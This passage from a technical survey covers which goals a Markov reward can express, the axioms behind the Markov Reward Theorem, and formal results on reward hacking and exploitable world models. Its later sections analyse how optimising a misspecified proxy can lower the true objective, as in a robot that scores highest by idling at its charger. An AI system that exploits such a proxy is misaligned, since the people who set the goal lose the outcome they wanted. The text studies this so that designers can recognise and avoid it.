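Skalse and Abate prove in general that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of them. That excludes MaxMin, strict priority and "maximise speed provided accuracy reaches a threshold", except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) gives a biological example in which an animal gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival threshold. The animal's best policy may be to choose at random whether to forage, with a probability of one half, whereas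 an objective based on a single reward always has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic.

Many people are averse to risk and would take a certain return of 5 over a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists model this by applying a curve that flattens out, such as a logarithm, to the total, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discounts of 0.5 or more, no reward has a return equal to such a curve applied to another reward's return, because two rewards that rank all trajectories the same way must have returns that differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. The result covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including ones that a given environment makes impossible. If only possible sequences count, a reward can reproduce any curve in a tree-shaped environment, where the system never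 returns to a state. Skalse and Abate argue that building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would not work anywhere else.

Their third class, *modal* goals, concerns what a system could do rather than what it does. For example, a robot might be required always to be able to return to the start, even if it never does. If it can jump down into a yard, jumping breaks the rule unless the yard has a ramp. A designer who knows whether there is a ramp can set the right reward for jumping, but no single reward is right in both cases. Skalse and Abate prove that the same is true of all modal goals, apart from those that only appear to depend on the environment. To set the reward in a large environment, the designer would have to work out every state from which the robot can get back, which defeats the purpose of a system that learns about its surroundings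 for itself. Skalse and Abate sketch a method in which the system learns how well it could reach the start and feeds that estimate into its reward, but they haven't tested it.

Some of these goals can be expressed by using more than one number. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives each step a list of rewards and accepts a policy if each total reaches its own threshold. Two numbers are enough for the task of using a different action in each place. Mopping earns (1, −1), sweeping earns (0, 0), and the thresholds are 2 and −8, so the discounted amount of mopping must lie between 2 and 8.

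| Policy | Discounted mopping | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | No |
| 12 | 4.74 | Yes |
| 21 | 5.26 | Yes |
| 22 | 10 | No |
| Toss a coin at every step | 5 | Yes |

Miura proves that any set of deterministic policies has a list of rewards and thresholds that works, as long as no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. In the last row of the table, which isn't part of Miura's example, a robot that tosses a coin at every step passes even though it will often do the same thing in both places. The guarantee covers only the policies that the designer has sorted, and a system that learns may well try others. The number of rewards could also be large, since the proof allows one for every unacceptable policy.

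### Adding memory to the state

The standard reply to these examples is that if the right action depends on the past, the state should include the relevant part of the past. Suppose the robot's state includes its last action as well as its location, and it earns 1 whenever its action differs from the last one. Policies 12 and 21 then earn nothing on the first step and 1 on every step after that, for a value of 9. Policies 11 and 22 earn 0. This simple Markov reward expresses the task, which no Markov reward could do with the original two states, but it requires five states (the start, plus each location with each possible last action).

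The same fix works for many ordinary instructions. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the examples of bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it, and serving food only if the server's hands have stayed clean since they were last washed. Abel and colleagues don't dispute that rewards could depend on history, but they treat the environment, including its states, as given, and note that such rewards raise the question of whether the states have to change too.

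*Reward machines* are a systematic way to add memory. As described in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), they have a finite number of internal states, which change when certain events occur and determine the current reward. In one example, a robot should deliver coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee" state and moves to a "has coffee" state when the robot picks up a cup. Reaching the office then earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Breaking a decoration at any point ends the task with no reward. Because the reward for entering the office depends on the past, it is Markov in the combination of location and machine state but not in location alone. Ordinary learning algorithms work on that combination.

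The first drawback of this repair is size, because the number of combinations is the number of environment states times the number of machine states. Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce the burden by reusing experience. For example, a robot that enters the office without coffee can still learn the route for when it has some. Storing the full history adds far more states. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that a history of H steps can increase the number of states to the order of (states + actions)ᴴ. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is 14¹⁰, or about 289 billion. Sometimes a short summary of the history is enough. That paper combines aims that discount the future at different rates, and one extra number per aim is sufficient.

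The second drawback is that the designer has to know which events to remember. A reward machine needs a labelling function, supplied by the designer, that detects events such as "picked up coffee" or "broke a decoration". *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* presents algorithms that learn the missing memory from experience, but they do this by learning which histories earn reward, so they already need a source of correct rewards.

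A reward machine has finite memory, so it can count visits to a place only up to a fixed number. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines to tasks that involve counting, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to rewards that vary at random.

To account for risk, a designer can add the running total of reward to the state. If runs end and there is no discount, the designer can then replace each reward with the square root of the new total minus the square root of the old one. These new rewards add up to the square root of the final total, so a certain 5 is worth 2.24 and a 50% chance of 11 is worth only 1.66. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds the running total to the state, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*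 (2025) develops planning methods for problems with a similar running quantity, called a stock. Because the total can take any value, the set of states is no longer finite.

Some of the goals in this section can't be expressed even by a reward that depends on the entire past. Modal goals still require knowledge of the environment, because the robot can't learn from a record of the past whether the yard has a ramp. MaxMin can't be expressed either. A system could toss a coin once, at the start, and then be always quick or always careful. On average it earns 5 for speed and 5 for accuracy, so MaxMin ranks it above both pure policies. But each of its runs is a run of one pure policy or the other, so under any reward based on the past, the mixture's value is halfway between the values of the two pure policies and can't be above both.

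## The assumptions that turn preferences into a reward

Starting from a few assumptions about what a goal is, Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent a person's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. The latest revision of their paper links to a version of this result, the *Markov Reward Theorem*, in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The deduction is therefore sound, and any human goal that no Markov reward can represent must violate one of the assumptions or axioms.

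The theorem builds on two earlier results. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) derives a reward with a variable discount from seven axioms. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) reaches a similar result by adding one axiom to four classical ones.

### Goals as preferences over histories

The theorem uses the earlier account of goals, in which a goal is a preference between lotteries over histories. The observations in a history may be those made by the designer instead of the system. For example, a robot's reward can depend on dust behind the sofa that the homeowner can see and the robot can't, provided that the homeowner supplies the reward.

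One policy ranks at least as high as another if, from some length onwards, the histories it produces always rank at least as high. The theorem uses reward to compare policies in the same way. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, its expected total reward is always at least as high. The discount can vary from step to step and take any value from 0 to 1. A constant discount below 1 gives the usual return, a discount of 1 throughout gives a plain sum, and a discount of 0 marks the end of an episode.

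Abel and Ho call "from some length onwards" a natural choice, but one of several. Preferences can then go back and forth for a long time, provided they eventually settle. They may never settle. Suppose there is no discount, and one robot's running total alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 while another's alternates 0, 1, 0, 1. The lead changes at every step, so neither policy is at least as good as the other, and they don't tie. Pitis avoids this by requiring that what a policy does in the distant future matters less and less.

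### Completeness

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the first four axioms in the 1940s. From here on, A, B and C are lotteries over histories, not the robot's two places. A ≽ B means A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means they are equally good.

*Completeness*, which policy orderings also have to satisfy, requires that A ≽ B or B ≽ A for every pair.

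Some goods seem to have no common measure. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, and quotes the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can only be greater than a billiard ball in some respect, such as mass or length. If the walk and the breakfast were tied, a slightly better cup of coffee would make a person prefer the breakfast. Often it doesn't, which suggests that the person has no ranking of the two.

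A defender of completeness can answer that a system has to do something, and that the situation usually supplies the missing basis for comparison. Someone who hasn't eaten since yesterday can easily compare a walk with breakfast. But a person can be forced to choose between two options without having a preference. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without completeness. In it, a single scale can still match every preference a person has, but it also ranks pairs that the person left unranked. A designer may accept these extra rankings because they contradict nothing the person said, but they don't come from anyone's preferences.

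*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* argues that completeness fails for living things because evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers, and no ranking puts one above the other. The example seems to concern evolution, which has no preferences that could be complete or incomplete, rather than a person with a goal.

### Transitivity

*Transitivity* is the other requirement on policy orderings: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. It sounds harmless, but a person who dislikes regret can easily violate it. Suppose a die decides what three tickets pay:

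| Ticket | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | £1 | £2 | £3 |
| Y | £2 | £3 | £1 |
| Z | £3 | £1 | £2 |

Someone who hates finding out that the other ticket would have paid more chooses Y over X, because Y pays more in two cases out of three. For the same reason, they choose Z over Y and X over Z.

The traditional reply is that anyone with such a cycle can be exploited. They would pay a penny to swap X for Y, another to swap Y for Z and a third to swap Z for X, and end up with the ticket they started with. The regretful person can answer that "Y when I could have had X" and "Y when I could have had Z" are different outcomes, so their preferences never formed a cycle.

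*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) turns this answer into a theory by applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to outcomes that include what would have happened under every other option. Preferences over these larger outcomes are transitive. A cycle can appear only when someone looks at the actual outcomes alone and changes which options are available.

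Their framework also covers the medical rule "do no harm", under which killing a patient with an experimental drug is worse than failing to save one with the standard treatment. Critics object that such a rule can recommend a revolver with a 1/6 chance of death over one with a 1/7 chance, if it counts lives saved by the safer gun half as much as deaths caused by it. Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can make sense elsewhere. A judge may release a defendant without bail even though bail would make a new arrest slightly less likely, because bail would also cause some arrests that wouldn't happen otherwise.

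Goals that depend on what would have happened under a different choice break the assumption that preferences are about histories. Two patients who took a drug and died have the same history, even if only one would have lived without it. Nobody observes both outcomes for one patient, so a designer usually can't calculate a policy's average value under such a goal from data. Koch and colleagues identify the exception, which is a utility that adds up a separate term for each option's outcome. In that case, the designer needs to know only the success rate of each treatment.

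### Independence

*Independence* requires that mixing in the same alternative never changes a preference. For any C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1,

A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

In an example from Bowling and colleagues, anyone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The two flips differ only on heads, where the first gives the preferred fruit.

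Limits on averages violate this axiom. Suppose a courier robot should maximise its deliveries, r₁, provided that the average change in its battery charge, r₂, is at least 0. It can drive carefully (A), drive fast (B) or recharge (C).

| Option | Average r₁ | Average r₂ | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 10 | −1 | No |
| C | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Half A, half C | 2 | 0.5 | Yes |
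| Half B, half C | 5 | 0 | Yes |

A ranks above B because B breaks the limit. But a half-and-half mix of B and C ranks above the same mix of A and C, because both mixes are within the limit and the one with B delivers more. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example.

The lender's demand for equal approval rates also violates independence. The lender prefers approving everyone to approving only group Y. Both policies approve Y, so independence implies that approving group X is better than denying it. But the lender also prefers denying everyone to approving only X. Both of these policies deny Y, so independence implies that denying X is better than approving it.

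Bowling and colleagues defend independence by pointing to a weaker requirement that it implies, *sequential consistency*, which they think is much harder to reject. Under this requirement, if one continuation of a history is better than another once that history has happened, it should also be better in a plan made beforehand. The courier's limit violates this requirement too. Before a coin toss, the best plan is to drive fast on heads and recharge on tails. Once the coin lands heads, only careful driving is within the limit, and the robot could justify driving fast only by the recharge it would have done on tails.

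The strength of this argument depends on what the limit is for. A single robot can't run on the charge it would have had if the coin had landed tails. But if a company runs a thousand robots, about half of them recharge, and the fleet's balance is near 0. The company could then state its limit as a preference about the history of the whole fleet, which need not violate independence.

Some learning algorithms deliberately break independence by adding a bonus for keeping choices random, which encourages exploration. In a standard version, a system with three actions worth 10 each values its situation at 11.10, although any lottery over those actions is worth exactly 10. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, reconciles the bonus with the classical axioms by applying independence only to chance events, not to the system's own choices. The ability to choose can be worth something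 extra because the system can still change its choice, whereas a lottery imposes its outcome.

Further axioms determine the size of the bonus and require each action's probability to be proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β sets how strongly the system favours better actions. One of these axioms requires the ratio of two actions' probabilities to depend only on the difference in their values, whatever other actions are available. Pitis accepts that this is unreasonable when actions are near-copies. Three buttons with the same effect would still earn the bonus, even though having three is no more useful than having one.

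### Continuity

*Continuity* requires a break-even point. If A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some probability p,

pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

Let A be a parcel that arrives on time, B one that arrives an hour late, and C an injury during the delivery. If an injury is as bad as a million hours of delay, B is as good as a gamble that gives C with a probability of one in a million and A otherwise.

People who give safety absolute priority deny that such a point exists. No single score can then represent their ranking, as the example of the door and the plants showed. Constrained goals have the same problem. The courier's careful driving, at (4, 0), ranks above a slower but acceptable option at (1, 0), which ranks above fast driving at (10, −1). Mixing in any amount of fast driving breaks the limit, so no mixture of careful and fast driving ties with the slower option.

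The usual reply is that people who endorse absolute priorities don't live by them. Someone who says that no convenience is worth a risk to life will still drive across town to a better bakery, and societies that regard punishing the innocent as intolerable still run courts that sometimes do it. This is good evidence that strict priority doesn't describe what people accept, but weaker evidence about what they value, since they might regard taking some of these risks as a moral failure.

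### A number for every history

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that these four axioms hold exactly when there is a utility function u that assigns a number to every history, such that people prefer whichever lottery has the higher average utility. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show how to find these numbers. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which people like it exactly as much as a lottery with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. For example, suppose an apple is the best outcome and chocolate is the worst. If people like a banana as much as a 60% chance of an apple and a 40% chance of chocolate, the banana's utility is 0.6.

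If the reward may depend on the whole past, the first four axioms are enough. The reward for a step is then the utility of the history with that step minus the utility of the history without it, and these differences add up to the utility of the entire run. The fifth axiom is needed only for a reward that doesn't depend on earlier steps.

### Temporal γ-indifference

The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, concerns a step t that comes before two different futures. Write t·A for the lottery that begins with t and continues as A. For every t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

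[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A.

This is easier to read in terms of utilities:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

Putting t first multiplies the gap between any two futures by the same factor.

Suppose t is an hour's wait in a restaurant, and a fair coin decides whether a guest gets a good dinner or a sandwich. If γ(t) is 1, the guest doesn't care whether the wait comes before the dinner or the sandwich. An impatient guest would rather have it come before the sandwich, so their γ(t) is below 1.

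The odds at which the guest becomes indifferent reveal the exact discount. Compare two gambles:

- With probability q, wait and then have dinner; otherwise, have the sandwich at once.
- With probability q, wait and then have the sandwich; otherwise, have dinner at once.

If these tie when q is 10/19, or about 53%, then γ(t) = (1 − q)/q = 0.9. The preferences determine the discount, so the designer can't choose it separately. They also determine whether the objective is a discounted return, a plain total or a total that stops at the end of an episode.

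The theorem now follows in two lines. Give the empty history a utility of 0, let B be the empty history, and define the reward r(t) as u(t), the utility of the single step t. For any history h, the equation above becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

This is the usual return, computed one step at a time. Conversely, any utility of this form satisfies all five axioms.

The reward is unique except for its scale, so a designer may double every reward but may not add 5 to each. Adding 5 made no difference to the cleaning robot because its runs never ended. Here people also compare histories of different lengths, and an extra 5 per step would favor longer ones.

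Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the reward and the discount from a person's preferences, if those preferences are known to satisfy the axioms. It compares the utility u of each single step t with the utility of taking that step twice, and sets the discount γ(t) to u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. With 10 observations and 4 actions, the person has to place 80 short histories on a scale instead of ranking more than a million policies. The formula fails for a step with zero utility, but following that step with a different one solves the problem.

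### Can the discount vary, or exceed 1?

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from *memorylessness*, which requires that A ≽ B exactly when t·A ≽ t·B. This gives the same formula, except that the factor can be any positive number. A stronger axiom, *additivity*, fixes the factor at 1, so rewards add up. Under an even stronger axiom, only the starting and final states count. They think this axiom suits chess and tennis but not figure skating, where the whole performance matters.

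Pitis also allows factors above 1, as long as the future is discounted in the long run. The standard argument against them is that repeating one step forever would make utilities grow without limit. Pitis replies that such a history may be impossible, like a chess game that only repeats the same opening move, and that nobody needs a preference about it.

Using one fixed discount for every step, as most systems do, further restricts which preferences a reward can represent. In Pitis's example, a walker follows one of three paths along a cliff forever and can jump down to a lower path but never climb back. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50, and routes that include jumps are also assigned values. With a fixed discount, no reward that depends only on the path and the action reproduces all these values. At a discount of 0.9, the reward that fits the values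 of the other routes makes the low path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

Pitis proves that for any preferences that satisfy the seven axioms and have a best policy, some reward with a fixed discount makes that policy optimal and assigns it the correct value. The same reward can still rank the other policies incorrectly.

### Promises, desert and habit

Suppose that giving a spare concert ticket to the biggest fan is better than giving it to Sam, but that a promise to Sam reverses the order. This preference violates temporal γ-indifference, because a factor between 0 and 1 can shrink or close the gap between two futures but can't reverse it. Preferences that depend on what people deserve violate it in the same way. Fining someone is worse than leaving them alone, unless they have committed an offence. Preferences can also reverse depending on what someone is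 used to. A week in a modest hotel may be better than a week at home for a traveller who has been camping, but worse for one who has just left a palace.

Adding memory to the state fixes this too. If the state at every later step records that the ticket was promised to Sam, giving it to someone else is a bad step in its own right. As before, the designer has to decide how much the state should record.

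Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the answer from the preferences themselves, for problems that end after a fixed number of steps. Two pasts can share a state if they leave the world in the same physical condition, the person is indifferent between them under every plan for the future, and both of these remain true after any further step added to both pasts. A spoken promise and a written one would share a state if the person treats them alike. Haskell proves that grouping pasts this way gives the smallest memory that still allows preferences to be evaluated step by step. In the worst case this memory is as large as the full history, but a person who cares about promises probably doesn't care about the order in which they were made, so the state could omit that order.

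### Which premise each counterexample breaks

Bowling and colleagues use the theorem to explain the two kinds of counterexample that Abel and colleagues found. In one kind, Alice prefers one policy to another even though they differ only in what the robot would do in a state it never reaches. This breaks the assumption that a policy's value depends only on the histories it produces. Pitis has an axiom to the same effect, called the "irrelevance of unrealizable actions".

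Alice's wish for a different action in each place violates temporal γ-indifference. If the robot sweeps the first place, she wants it to mop the second, and if it mops the first, she wants it to sweep the second. Whether she would prefer mopping or sweeping the second place considered alone, or has no preference, at least one of these first steps must reverse her preference or create one where there was a tie, which no discount can do.

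Knowing which axiom a goal breaks also lets us predict whether adding memory to the state will allow a reward to express it. A preference for a guaranteed 5 over a 50% chance of 11 can satisfy the first four axioms and break only the fifth, so adding the running total to the state is enough. MaxMin, which ranks policies by their worst average, breaks independence, so even a reward based on the entire past can't express it.

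### Rational goals and irrational people

People's choices regularly violate these axioms. Koch and colleagues recount an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, based on a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people chose a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also chose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of options is the first with every probability divided by four, so independence requires people to choose the same prize both times.

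Bowling and colleagues answer by distinguishing goals from the behaviour that follows from them. Their theorem assumes that people can express their goals rationally, not that they act on them rationally. This is a good answer for ordinary lapses, since someone who wants to be fit but skips the gym still has a coherent goal.

The view that these choices are mistakes is less convincing when people stand by them. Paul Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that many people kept violating independence after hearing the argument for it. Koch and colleagues show that regret could explain the pattern, since turning down a certain $3,000 and getting nothing would hurt more than losing a gamble that was always likely to fail. If regret is the reason, the choice reflects a goal that depends on what else could have happened, rather than a mistake in pursuing a goal.

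Even when someone's preferences are clearly inconsistent, somebody has to decide which of them is the goal. Bowling and colleagues mention a person who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but who prefers the $100 once day 100 arrives. A reward can express either preference if it is held consistently. Waiting for the $110 is always better if the daily discount factor is above 10/11, and always worse if it is below. The axioms rule out holding both preferences, but they don't determine which one is the person's real goal.

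## When a nearly right objective ranks policies wrongly

Even when people's preferences satisfy all five axioms, a designer has to write down or learn the reward that represents them, and will probably get some of the numbers wrong. For the robot with two places, changing one reward from 1 to 2 moved a policy people hate above one they find tolerable. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out which errors can cause such a reversal.

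They compare two reward functions over the same set of policies in the same environment. The two are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies in the same order. A reward is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value. A proxy and a true objective are *hackable* if some change of policy raises the first and lowers the second, which means that there are policies π and π′ with

V_proxy(π′) > V_proxy(π) and V_true(π′) < V_true(π).

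If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy can still differ from the true objective by creating or breaking ties. A *simplification* ties some policies that the true objective separates, but it never reverses a preference or breaks a tie.

A trivial reward is unhackable for any true objective because no change of policy raises it, but nobody can train a system on it. A useful proxy would have to be both unhackable and nontrivial, and it would save the designer work only if it didn't have to be equivalent to the true objective.

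### A robot with three rooms

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A deterministic policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, and its value is the sum of the rewards for those rooms. Suppose people value all three rooms equally, so the true rewards are (1, 1, 1). One designer leaves out the kitchen and writes (1, 1, 0), while another rewards only the attic and writes (1, 0, 0).

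| Rooms cleaned | True value | Proxy (1, 1, 0) | Proxy (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy (1, 0, 0) is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which has twice the true value. The proxy (1, 1, 0) is unhackable over these eight policies, since no policy with a higher proxy value has a lower true value. But it isn't a simplification, because cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen have the same true value, and the proxy ranks the attic higher.

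A designer can also include every room but ignore differences between them. If the true rewards are (1, 1.5, 2), the proxy (1, 1, 1) is a simplification. If the kitchen is really worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom, which are together worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, that a proxy can safely leave things out if together they matter less than any single thing it includes. The rule can fail when the included rooms differ in value. Suppose the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 0.9, and the proxy differs only in giving the kitchen 0. The kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms, so the omission satisfies the rule. But the proxy still ranks the bedroom alone, truly worth 1.5, above the attic and kitchen together, truly worth 1.9.

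### What chance does to the safe proxy

The proxy (1, 1, 0) was safe only because the robot had just eight policies to choose from. Suppose the robot can also clean a room with some probability. Always cleaning the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1, while cleaning the attic half the time has a proxy value and a true value of 0.5. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy value but halves the true value.

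With deterministic policies, the proxy could rise only by a whole room at a time, which was always enough to make up for losing the kitchen. A robot that can randomise can raise the proxy slightly while never cleaning the kitchen. If it cleans only the attic, one time in a hundred, it scores 0.01 on the proxy, compared with 0 for always cleaning the kitchen, but does worse by 0.99 on the true objective.

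The same thing happens to every proxy that isn't equivalent to the true objective. We can see why geometrically if we describe each policy by the probabilities that the robot cleans the attic, bedroom and kitchen. Each policy is then a point in a cube, and the deterministic policies are its eight corners. True value rises fastest in the direction (1, 1, 1), and proxy value in the direction (1, 1, 0), about 35 degrees away. If we scale both directions to length 1 and subtract the true one from the proxy one, we get roughly (0.13, 0.13, −0.58), which means slightly more cleaning in the attic and bedroom and much less in the kitchen. Half of this step takes a robot that cleans each room 50% of the time to about 56%, 56% and 21%. Its proxy value rises from 1.00 to 1.13, and its true value falls from 1.50 to 1.34.

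This recipe works for any two arrows that point in different directions. If θ is the angle between them, the step raises the proxy value by a positive multiple of 1 − cos θ and lowers the true value by a positive multiple of the same number. There is no such step only when θ is zero, in which case the two objectives rank all policies the same way.

A policy's value is linear in its visit counts, but in most environments it isn't a simple sum over action probabilities, because an early choice affects which states come later. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a policy can vary slightly in every direction, so can its visit counts, and the argument from the cube then applies.

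Their main theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states, all reachable, and at least two actions. On any set of policies that contains an open set, two unhackable rewards must be equivalent unless at least one of them is trivial. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes at least one policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's. The set of all policies that depend only on the current state is one example.

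Policies with memory allow a shorter proof. Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, and take one policy that is best under both and another that is worst under both. A robot can mix these two policies by tossing a weighted coin at the start to decide which to follow. Changing the weight gives every expected reward between the worst and the best, so any other policy ties with some mixture under the first reward and some mixture under the second. If those mixtures differ, one halfway between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, which contradicts unhackability. Each policy must therefore tie with the same mixture under both rewards, which makes the rewards equivalent.

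The theorem still applies if a designer ignores bad policies because a good learning algorithm won't settle on them. The policies within any fixed margin of the best contain an open set, so the theorem covers them. It also covers the policies that take one favoured action at least 99% of the time in every state, since they contain an open set too.

People often hope to give a system a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, without describing everything else they care about. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if such a reward is a proxy for those broader values, it is hackable unless both rank all policies the same way.

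### When only some policies are possible

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies is finite, every true reward has a proxy that is non-trivial, unhackable and not equivalent to it. One way to find such a proxy is to rotate the arrow representing the true reward gradually towards its opposite. The ranking of policies stays the same at first. The first change is that two or more policies tie, and the reward at that point is a suitable proxy that has not reversed the order of any pair.

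*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) repairs a gap in the argument by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Suppose a robot has one room and three policies, which clean it never, half the time or always. Every reward ranks these policies in that order, in the reverse order, or all equal. The first tie is therefore among all three, and the proxy at that point is trivial.

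Even where safe proxies exist, there may be few of them. In an example with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues counted 24 ways to order the four deterministic policies without ties. Rewards can express 12 of these orderings, and in each of the 12, only one pair of policies can be tied without tying all four. The theorem about open sets seems more relevant to systems that learn by adjusting probabilities a little at a time, because they don't stay within a finite set of policies.

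### Right reward, wrong world

A system that plans ahead relies on a *world model*, an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each new state. An error in this model can reverse the ranking of policies even if every reward is correct. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model and the real environment *exploitable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the value the model predicts while lowering the real value. The paper proves that, on any set of policies that contains an open set, every pair of world models is exploitable unless both rank the policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same value. This result closely parallels the theorem about rewards.

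Value isn't linear in the transition probabilities, so instead of comparing two fixed arrows, the proof compares the directions in which the two values rise fastest at each policy. If these directions ever differ, a small step raises one value and lowers the other. If they agree wherever both exist, the two rankings are the same everywhere. For finite sets, the paper finds no guarantee like the one for rewards. But in its counterexample, every possible world model ranks the three policies in the same order, so no error in the model could mislead anyone.

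The paper also measures how much an exploitable model can reduce the robot's return. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays on a ledge and nothing once it falls. One gait never slips, and the other slips off with a probability of 1% per step. A world model that swaps their slip probabilities is off by only 0.01 for each gait, but it ranks the slippery gait higher. At a discount of 0.9, the safe gait is worth 10 and the slippery gait 9.17, so choosing the slippery gait loses 0.83. At a discount of 0.99, the values are 100 and 50.25, so the same error loses about half the return.

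Small errors therefore matter more to a system that looks further ahead. Let δ be the largest error in the model, measured as the total probability it puts in the wrong place for any one action, and let ε be the largest loss the designer will tolerate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model and reality never disagree about two policies by more than ε in both directions as long as 1/(1 − discount) is at most

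H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The paper calls H the *safe horizon*. With an error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is 11, which corresponds to a discount of about 0.91. The bound is tight because the robot on the ledge attains it. A horizon of 100 with the same tolerance would need an error of about one in ten thousand. Even if the tolerance were raised to 10, to keep it in proportion to the larger values, the error would need to be about one in nine hundred.

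### How much an inversion matters

The strict definition counts every inversion, however slight. If the true rewards for the three rooms are (1, 1, 1), the proxies (1, 1, 0.99) and (1, 1, 0) are both hackable. But a policy change that raises the first proxy's value can only lower the true value by less than 0.01, and the best policy under that proxy is still to clean every room. More generally, if each proxy reward is within c of the true one, each policy's proxy value is within c/(1 − discount) of its true value, so a change that raises the proxy value can only lower the true value by less than 2c/(1 − discount). With c at 0.01 and a discount of 0.9, this bound is 0.2.

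So an inexact objective can be good enough if its errors are small everywhere and the horizon is short, but both conditions matter. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that is correct in every state but one, where it gives a small reward for reaching something that is useful only as a means. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 100 for each parcel it delivers and needs about 100 steps per delivery, an average of 1 per step. The proxy also gives it 5 for every step it spends at its charger. This error is a twentieth of the reward for a parcel, but the robot can collect it at every step, so it scores highest on the proxy by never leaving the charger, where it gets 5 per step instead of 1 and delivers nothing.

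The definition also counts inversions that no training process is likely to find. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is "arguably too strict", mainly because it is symmetric. A complicated policy with a low proxy value and a huge true value makes a pair of objectives hackable, but does little harm if the system never finds it. For example, they note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. Simple policies of this kind are more worrying, because the designer may come to trust a system that finds one early and then abandons it for a higher proxy value.

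They suggest ignoring inversions that lower the true objective by less than some ε, or weighting each inversion by the chance that training reaches it, but leave both ideas to later work. Their theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every path training might take. A weaker guarantee requires an assumption about the proxy's errors, how far the system departs from known behaviour, or when training stops.

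### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that are correct about everything they include but leave out something people care about. In its example, a company ranks posts for its users and cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are expensive to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The company's proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

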